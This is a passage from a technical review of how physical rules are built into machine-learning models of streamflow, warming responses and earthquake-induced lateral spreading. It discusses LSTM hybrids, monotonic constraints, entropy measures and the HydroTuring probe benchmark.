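The larger dataset did make the LSTM less sensitive to changes in the fixed descriptions of each watershed that the networks also receive, such as its average temperature and dryness. When Wi and Steinschneider adjusted these descriptions to match the warmer climate, all three Great Lakes networks predicted unrealistic increases in flow in 15% to 40% of places, depending on the network and formula. The national LSTM's predictions changed little.

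Even the network with the evaporation limit had this problem. The limit sets a maximum water loss but no minimum, and warming raises the maximum. A network can therefore satisfy both the water balance and the limit and still predict that less water evaporates in warmer air.

### Daniel Klotz's objection

Daniel Klotz, a coauthor of both flood studies described above, reviewed Wi and Steinschneider's paper. His first review appears in the paper's published discussion under the title "When the rooster crows the sun rises". Klotz objected that nobody should expect an LSTM to handle the warming test. Raising the temperature by 4 °C while leaving sunlight, humidity and wind unchanged creates combinations of weather that never occurred in the training data. A network uses whatever correlations help it predict, so it can easily go wrong when an experimenter breaks them.

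In the second round of review, Klotz still argued that the results could show only that these LSTMs didn't adjust as expected to one arbitrary and somewhat unrealistic change, not whether LSTMs in general are physically plausible. Klotz wanted the introduction to warn readers about this, but recommended publication and praised the network with the evaporation limit as simple and well thought through.

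In *Response to Reviewers*, Wi and Steinschneider accept much of this. They had written that a standard LSTM "is not able" to predict realistic responses, and they changed this to say that it "did not" predict them. They also adopted Klotz's suggestion that modelers need either large datasets with conditions similar to the future climate or theory to guide the choice of model. But they left the explanation of the problem in the discussion section because they thought it would make the introduction too dense, especially for students.

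Klotz is right that this experiment can't settle what LSTMs are capable of, but that doesn't make the LSTM's projections safer to use. Climate projections show temperature rising more clearly and consistently than the other causes of evaporation, so the past correlation between temperature and sunlight will probably weaken. Even if nobody should have expected better from it, an LSTM that depends on that correlation could mislead a water manager.

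A fairer test would take all its inputs from a climate model, so that temperature, humidity, radiation and rain changed together in a physically consistent way. Wi and Steinschneider recommend this for future work, but they warn that the usual statistical corrections to climate model output can disturb the relationships between the inputs.

The process-based models are also an imperfect standard. They agreed that average flow would fall but disagreed about low flows. When both used the Priestley–Taylor estimates, HBV mostly predicted that low flows would rise, while SAC-SMA predicted that they would fall.

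### Inputs that keep their range

Climate models are too coarse to simulate individual clouds, so they need simpler formulas for the combined effect of clouds and other small processes. Neural networks can replace these formulas, but a network that does well on its own can become inaccurate or unstable once it interacts with the rest of the climate model. The risk is greater in a climate unlike the one in its training data.

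One partial remedy is to change the inputs so that their values stay within the range of the training data. For example, the vapor pressure of saturated air is about 26% higher at 29 °C than at 25 °C. A network that takes the amount of vapor as an input may therefore receive values in a warmer climate that were absent from its training data. If it takes relative humidity instead, saturated air has a value of 100% at both temperatures.

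Transforming a model's inputs into quantities such as relative humidity uses physical knowledge without constraining the output. This has improved neural networks when they run inside climate models, but it may not be enough for a very different climate. It also works only if the process depends on the transformed quantity. Relative humidity is useful for predicting when clouds form, but the amount of rain they can produce also depends on the amount of vapor.

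### Matching the constraint to the change

None of these flood and warming experiments trained a model with a monotonic rule, but a hypothetical watershed can show what such a rule could do. Suppose 1,000 mm of precipitation falls each year, of which 600 mm evaporates and 400 mm reaches the river. After 4 °C of warming, potential evapotranspiration rises from 800 to 880 mm a year, and the correct flow falls from 400 to 370 mm.

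A prediction of 420 mm from an unconstrained model would be the California mistake. A rule that annual flow never rises with temperature would prevent it, but conservation wouldn't, because 580 mm of evaporation balances the budget. A prediction of 320 mm would be the Great Lakes mistake, which the monotonic rule allows because flow has fallen.

An annual limit on evaporation would also permit 320 mm, since the implied loss of 680 mm is well below 880 mm. Wi and Steinschneider apply a much stricter daily limit. On a cool, cloudy day with 1 mm of potential evapotranspiration, the network can't discard more than 1 mm, even if its total for the year is still well below the annual limit. This strictness is probably why their limit worked where a looser one might not have.

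The monotonic rule also has to apply over the right period. A rule that daily flow never rises with temperature would be wrong in a snowy watershed, because a warm day melts snow. The rule makes more sense where nearly all precipitation falls as rain, but LSTMs often break it there. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* examined 672 North American catchments where LSTMs predicted flow well. In more than 70% of the rain-dominated catchments, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow, even without rain.

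For extreme floods, a more useful constraint would let the predicted flow keep growing with rainfall and set how quickly the water reaches the river. HBV's equations let the flow keep growing but can release the water too slowly. Requiring at least a certain share of any additional rain to reach the river within a day would address both problems, but the right share depends on the ground and how wet it already is.

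## Whether obeying a rule shows that a model has the right reasons

A model can satisfy a rule for every possible input and still respond wrongly in ways that the rule doesn't cover. Kumar found this in models of the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The data describe 7,291 sites, and the ground moved sideways by more than 0.3 m at 42% of them. Each model uses four inputs to predict whether a site spread sideways: the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest riverbank or other open edge, the slope of the ground, and the strength of the shaking as a fraction of the acceleration of gravity (g).

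### Four rules for Christchurch

Kumar wrote four rules that any model of these sites should obey:

| Rule | Where it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater | Groundwater deeper than 5 m | No spreading predicted |
| Shaking | Everywhere | Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk |
| Distance | More than 2.5 km from an open edge, with shaking below 0.35 g | No spreading predicted |
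| Flat ground | As for the distance rule, with a slope below 0.1% | No spreading predicted |

Only the shaking rule is monotonic. Any model that satisfies the distance rule also satisfies the flat-ground rule. The thresholds come partly from Christchurch itself, where no recorded spreading reached beyond 2.5 km and the weakest shaking that caused any was 0.37 g.

To check a rule, Kumar's software writes each tree as a chain of if-then statements, adds the trees together and uses a solver to look for an input that breaks the rule. Kumar illustrates this with two small trees, where a total score above zero means "spreading". When the groundwater is deeper than 5 m, the first tree gives −0.1 for weak shaking and 0.05 for strong shaking. The second gives 0.2 within 1 km of an open edge, such as a riverbank, and −0.3 farther away. Strong shaking near a river therefore gives 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25,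 so the model predicts spreading despite the deep groundwater, which breaks the groundwater rule. The real XGBoost model has 100 trees with 2,380 leaf values in total, so the solver uses logic to rule out whole groups of combinations instead of listing them.

Kumar checked two XGBoost models and three explainable boosting machines, the additive models that InterpretML builds:

| Model | Accuracy | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
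|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| XGBoost, monotonic in three inputs | 69.3% | Broken | Met | Broken | Broken |
| Additive, unconstrained | 80.1% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Additive, monotonic in shaking | 70.5% | Broken | Met | Broken | Broken |
| Additive, monotonic in all four inputs | 67.2% | Broken | Met | Met | Met |

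The monotonic XGBoost model still breaks the groundwater rule because a nearby open edge can outweigh deep groundwater. For a site 11 m from an edge with groundwater at 5.014 m, it predicts spreading even under the weakest shaking in the tested range. The constraints also removed more than half of XGBoost's accuracy advantage over a model that always predicts "no spreading", which would be right about 58% of the time.

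None of the 33 variants that Kumar trained was both more than 80% accurate and fully compliant. But across all 33, Kumar tested compliance with only the shaking rule, on 120 sampled combinations of the other inputs. The unconstrained XGBoost models broke the rule on all 120 combinations, and the constrained models broke it on none. The solver checked all four rules, but only for the models in the table.

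Sparse data, which Kumar blames for the wrong responses, can't be the whole explanation. Correcting the model only where data are sparse would barely change its accuracy on ordinary test sites, but the shaking rule alone lowered the additive model's accuracy by almost 10 percentage points. All the data come from one earthquake, so the strength of the shaking also indicates roughly where in the city a site is. The unconstrained models may have used it partly to infer location, for instance by learning that a district with fairly strong shaking had firmer ground. If so, some of their extra accuracy would disappear in the next earthquake, which will shake the city in a different pattern.

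An engineer who inspected individual predictions could easily miss these problems. Kumar applied SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the inputs, to a site with groundwater at 5.65 m where XGBoost gave a 91% chance of spreading. SHAP attributed the high risk to a nearby open edge, strong shaking and a steep slope, which sounds sensible, and ranked groundwater last. This ranking accurately described the model, which had given groundwater almost no weight, but the SHAP output did not show that groundwater this deep should have ruled out a high risk of spreading.

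### Hybrids that bypass their own physics

Kumar's constrained models at least obeyed the rules imposed on them. In a hybrid, the network can change what the physical equations do without changing their form. In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) examined hybrids in which an LSTM sets every parameter of a simple catchment model each day. If the catchment model is right, one fixed set of parameters should be enough, but if it is wrong, the LSTM has to keep adjusting them.

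They test this first on artificial data from a single water store with a known outflow:

$$Q = \frac{S^{1.2}}{24}$$

$S$ is the water in the store and $Q$ is the flow out of it. An LSTM attached to this same equation recovered the true parameters and kept them almost constant. An LSTM attached to a simpler store, $Q = S/k$, also predicted the flow almost perfectly, but only by constantly changing $k$. To give the right flow, $k$ has to be about 11.0 with 50 mm in the store and about 9.6 with 100 mm. The two hybrids had nearly the same NSE, although only one had the right equation.

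To measure this activity, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues use entropy, which is larger when values are more widely spread:

$$H = -\int p(x)\,\log p(x)\,dx$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability density of the values. For one number spread evenly over a range of width $w$, the entropy is $\log w$, so halving the range lowers it by 0.69. They calculate the entropy of all the LSTM's internal values together rather than that of the catchment parameters, because some catchment models have more parameters than others, and an extra parameter that barely changes would lower the total. The baseline is an LSTM that predicts flow directly, with no catchment model attached. If attaching a catchment model raises the entropy above the baseline, they take this as a sign that its equations made the task harder.

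They then used records from 671 British catchments and three catchment models. One, called SHM, is a simplified version of HBV. Another, Bucket, has a single store. The third, Nonsense, is wrong on purpose: rain goes straight into deep storage, moves up through the soil and only then reaches the river. These are the medians for test years that came after the training years:

| Catchment model | NSE, fixed parameters | NSE, hybrid | Entropy, hybrid |
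|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.75 | 0.84 | −113 |
| Bucket | 0.58 | 0.85 | −111 |
| Nonsense | 0.51 | 0.80 | −128 |
| None (LSTM alone) | – | 0.87 | −151 |

The LSTM raised the Nonsense model's NSE from 0.51 to 0.80, which is higher than SHM's NSE with fixed parameters. The LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91% of the catchments, and the plausible SHM hybrid had the lowest in only eight catchments. The hybrids' median entropies are as high as they would be if each of the LSTM's 64 internal numbers varied over a range 1.4 to 1.9 times as wide as in the LSTM alone.

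Álvarez Chaves and colleagues examined one catchment to see how the Nonsense hybrid predicted well. The LSTM kept the soil's capacity almost equal to the water already in it, so any water that entered overflowed at once. It also kept the deep store nearly constant. Although the hybrid was built as a chain of three stores, it behaved like a single store with a delay. The SHM hybrid hardly used its deep store there either. Every hybrid still conserved water, because the LSTM could change only the parameters, but a hydrologist who took the "soil" store to represent soil would have been misled.

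Comparing the stores with independent estimates may not expose this. In *Reply to RC2*, written to one of the paper's referees, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues report that soil water in the Nonsense hybrid correlated at 0.85 with estimates from a global weather dataset, compared with 0.86 for the SHM hybrid. They suggest that this is an easy test, because soil gets wetter when it rains and dries when it doesn't. The same doubt applies to the evaporation check that Feng and colleagues used to support their hybrids. In *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored*, Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026) conclude that it is "risky at best" to call a hybrid interpretable because of its prescribed constraints.

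### The referees' objections

In *Review for HESS manuscript*, an anonymous referee objects that entropy measures variability, not correctness. A parameter may need to vary because the weather data are noisy or because a real process changes with the seasons. The referee also thinks that letting every parameter vary gave the LSTM far too much freedom. This objection applies less to the hybrid that did best in held-out American regions, which lets only two parameters change daily and so has fewer ways to bypass its equations.

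In their *Author's response*, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues reported a new test in which only one SHM parameter could vary. The entropy was higher than with all eight parameters free, while the predictions were only slightly better than with fixed parameters. They explain that the LSTM was correcting the whole model through a single parameter. That is plausible, but the result also shows a weakness of the measure, because an LSTM with one adjustable parameter can do less to bypass the physics than one with eight, yet it gets the worse score. Entropy seems to measure how much the LSTM adjusts rather than how much of the original model is left.

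Low entropy doesn't prove that a constraint is honored either. The Nonsense hybrid had the lowest median entropy of the three hybrids because its structure was the easiest to turn into something useful. The published paper acknowledges this limitation and recommends looking at how the parameters and stores change over time. It also notes that entropies are properly comparable only between models that predict equally well, and that the models compared across all 671 catchments did not.

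Georgios Blougouras and Shijie Jiang, who also reviewed *When physics gets in the way*, object to its standard of success. Many modelers value physical constraints even when predictions don't improve, because they want estimates of evaporation or soil water as well as streamflow. Training on streamflow alone also lets errors in different parts of a model cancel out more easily. The anonymous referee still opposed publication after the first revision, but the editor accepted the paper after a second.

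The entropy scores are therefore hard to interpret, but the Nonsense example doesn't depend on them. In that example, a hybrid model that routed water through the ground in the wrong order still predicted streamflow well, conserved water and matched independent estimates of soil moisture.

### Thirty-seven tests of how models respond

The HydroTuring benchmark tests a model's responses directly instead of inferring them from its internal numbers. Of its 37 tests, which Li and colleagues call probes, 24 concern the conservation of mass, seven energy and six momentum (the physics of flow in channels). Every probe runs on several randomly generated cases, and a model must pass all of them.

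Eighteen of the probes compare two or more runs, usually differing in a single input, because a model that ignores an input can pass any test based on one run. Li and colleagues built flawed reference models to check the probes. One predicts the seasonal average whatever the weather. Another caps daily runoff at 25 mm, so it behaves normally in ordinary storms and always obeys the rule that more rain must not lower the flow. It passed the extreme-rain test on four of ten generated weather records, so that test uses three records. Only four of the 120 possible sets of three would miss the flaw.

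Li and colleagues ran 32 models, of which three were references with exact physics, 22 were process-based and seven were AI-based. Of the 28 models scored on at least five probes, only the three references passed every probe that applied to them. Process-based models passed 76% of the probes that applied to them, and AI-based models 74%.

The similar pass rates are limited evidence about AI-based models in general, because five of the seven are copies of one water-conserving network saved at different stages of training. The other two are an LSTM and a version of the HBV hybrid. The comparison does show that a model can use physical equations and still behave unphysically. All the process-based models with a reported long-term water balance came within 5% of closing it, but one simulated 363 mm of water in soil that could hold 320 mm, and another simulated 27% more evaporation than was possible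 in the given weather.

Irrigation was the probe that most models failed. It removes 380 mm of water over ten years, and 20 of the 27 models with a score showed no change in any part of their water budget. Those 20 budgets still balanced because they left out the withdrawal.

### What the flood-forecasting LSTM got wrong

The LSTM comes from the same line of models as a global flood-forecasting system. It reports only streamflow, so just 11 probes apply to it, and it failed six:

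| What changed | How the LSTM responded | What the probe requires |
|---|---|---|
| The largest storm grew up to tenfold | 7% of the added rain ran off | At least 10% |
| 120 mm of rain fell on one day | Runoff later dropped 0.18 mm a day below the original run | No drop on any later day |
| No rain fell for two years | Flow stayed near 0.3 mm a day | Flow recedes |
| Air warmed by 3 °C | Runoff fell by 0.088 mm per extra mm of evaporative demand | At least 0.10 mm |
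| Snow fell as rain instead | Total runoff changed by 8.4% of the rain | At most 5% |
| Weather came in hourly steps | Total runoff changed by 74% of the rain | At most 10% |

A rule that more rain never lowers the flow would directly address only the second of these failures. In the tenfold storm and in the warmer air, the response had the right direction but the wrong size. The exact reference model turned at least 56% of the added storm rain into runoff, while the LSTM turned only 7% into runoff. This is a serious error for a flood model, but a monotonic rule would allow it.

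The six failures aren't equally damaging. The LSTM has no input for the length of a time step, so when it received hourly weather it treated each hour as a day. That is a good reason not to run it on hourly data, but it is weak evidence about what the model learned from daily data. The warming result missed the limit narrowly, and only on three of the five weather records.

The water-conserving network is a cleaner test of whether building one law into a model makes it obey others. All five saved copies closed the water budget to within 0.001% of precipitation, but each failed between two and six other probes. One copy predicted 2.3 mm less runoff from a 60 mm storm on a wet catchment than on a dry one, and sometimes predicted less flow after extra rain. That copy, saved late in training, failed six probes, while the earliest failed two, so more training didn't fix the responses that conservation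 doesn't determine.

The HBV hybrid passed the storm and warming tests that the LSTM failed, probably because HBV's equations already describe those responses. But it failed six other tests, and its total runoff changed by an amount equal to 35% of the rain when snow fell as rain. In one run it produced 10,040 mm of runoff from 8,686 mm of rain, even though it had passed all three water-balance probes that applied to it.

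### The benchmark's limits

Of the 1,184 combinations of model and probe, 49% have no score, mostly because the model doesn't output the quantities that the probe needs. More than 80% of the energy and momentum combinations have no score. These gaps make the pass rates hard to compare, since each model is scored on a different set of probes. They also favor models that output few quantities. The LSTM can't fail a test of its water budget because its output doesn't show where the water goes, and three of the four models with scores on three or fewer probes passed all of those probes.

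Li and colleagues ran most probes on an invented catchment and had to supply the LSTM with substitutes for some of its usual inputs, such as radiation and air pressure. In an early run of the HBV hybrid, one reasonable choice about a missing catchment description changed two verdicts. A model may therefore fail because of how someone connected it to the benchmark. The pass limits are also partly conventions. The exact limit doesn't matter for long-term water balance, because any value between 2.6% and 15% would separate the evaluated models from the leaky one described at the start. But a slightly lower limit on the warming test would change the LSTM's result.

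Because the probes are public, a developer could tune a model to pass them, so Li and colleagues recommend keeping some private. They consider passing necessary for physical consistency but not sufficient for accurate predictions. They also plan to add real catchments. Until someone compares the probe results with later forecasts on real rivers, nobody will know whether a model that passes more probes is more reliable in a new place or climate.

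### Why compliance is weak evidence

A constraint guarantees only the property it specifies. The capped model, the Nonsense hybrid and Kumar's monotonic XGBoost model each obey a rule without responding correctly overall, and even a model that ignores the input can obey a rule.

Seeing a model obey a rule is evidence about what it learned only if it could have broken the rule. Suppose 50 of 100 unconstrained models have learned the right response to rain, and 10 of the other 50 happen to obey the rising rule anyway. If we test one of the 100 and it obeys, the chance that it has learned the right response rises from 50% to 50/60, or 83%. But if the modeler builds the rule into all 100 as a hard constraint, every model will pass whatever it has learned, so passing doesn't change the odds.

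The constraint may still have improved the odds of a correct model before the test, by ruling out some of the wrong ones. We can check this by looking at responses that nobody built in, and the evidence there is mixed. In Christchurch, the additive model with rules on all four inputs also met the distance and flat-ground rules, which Kumar hadn't imposed. But in the water-conserving network, little carried over from the single law to other responses.

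A small loss in performance from imposing a rule is not evidence that the unconstrained model already obeyed it, because Kriuk found the loss to be independent of how often that model breaks the rule.

### What a partial guarantee is worth

The anonymous referee of the entropy study argues that built-in physics is valuable even if incomplete, because it can ensure that, in the model, warmer air increases evaporation and rain, not humidity, drives runoff. Projections for a future climate depend on such responses, and entropy doesn't measure them.

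That is a good argument for equations that the network can't override, but it may not hold in a hybrid with daily parameters. Suppose that warming raises potential evapotranspiration from 4.0 to 4.4 mm a day, but the LSTM also responds to the warmth by lowering the share that actually evaporates from 80% to 70%. The hybrid's evaporation then falls from 3.2 to about 3.1 mm a day, even though its equation still makes evaporation increase with potential evapotranspiration. To guarantee that increase in the whole hybrid, the modeler would have to hold that parameter constant or stop it from depending on temperature.

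A monotonic rule on the final prediction doesn't have this weakness. If stronger shaking can never make a model less likely to predict spreading, and the model predicts spreading at a site under 0.40 g, it must also predict spreading there under any stronger shaking. An engineer planning for a larger earthquake can rely on this without running the model again, though the prediction may still be wrong for both earthquakes.

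Several monotonic rules together can also make other rules much easier to check. If a model's predicted risk falls with groundwater depth and distance and rises with slope and shaking, the riskiest site that the distance rule covers would have the shallowest groundwater and the steepest slope, lie 2.5 km from an open edge and experience shaking of 0.35 g. If the model doesn't predict spreading there, it can't predict it at any other site under the rule, so one prediction is enough to prove that the model obeys the rule. By comparison, the solver needed 22 minutes to find a violation of this rule in the unconstrained additive model.

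The same reasoning may explain why the fully constrained model met the distance rule even though no one imposed it. Only four training sites were more than 2.5 km from an open edge and had shaking below 0.35 g, so a flexible model could predict almost anything under those conditions. With monotonic rules, if the model predicts no spreading at a riskier site closer to the river, where data are plentiful, it must also predict none at safer sites farther away.

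*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking whether an arbitrary trained network is monotonic is as hard as certifying that small changes to its inputs can't change its answer. For networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLU, it classes the problem as co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and the time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. An auditor can avoid this check if monotonicity is built into the network through non-negative weights and rising activations.
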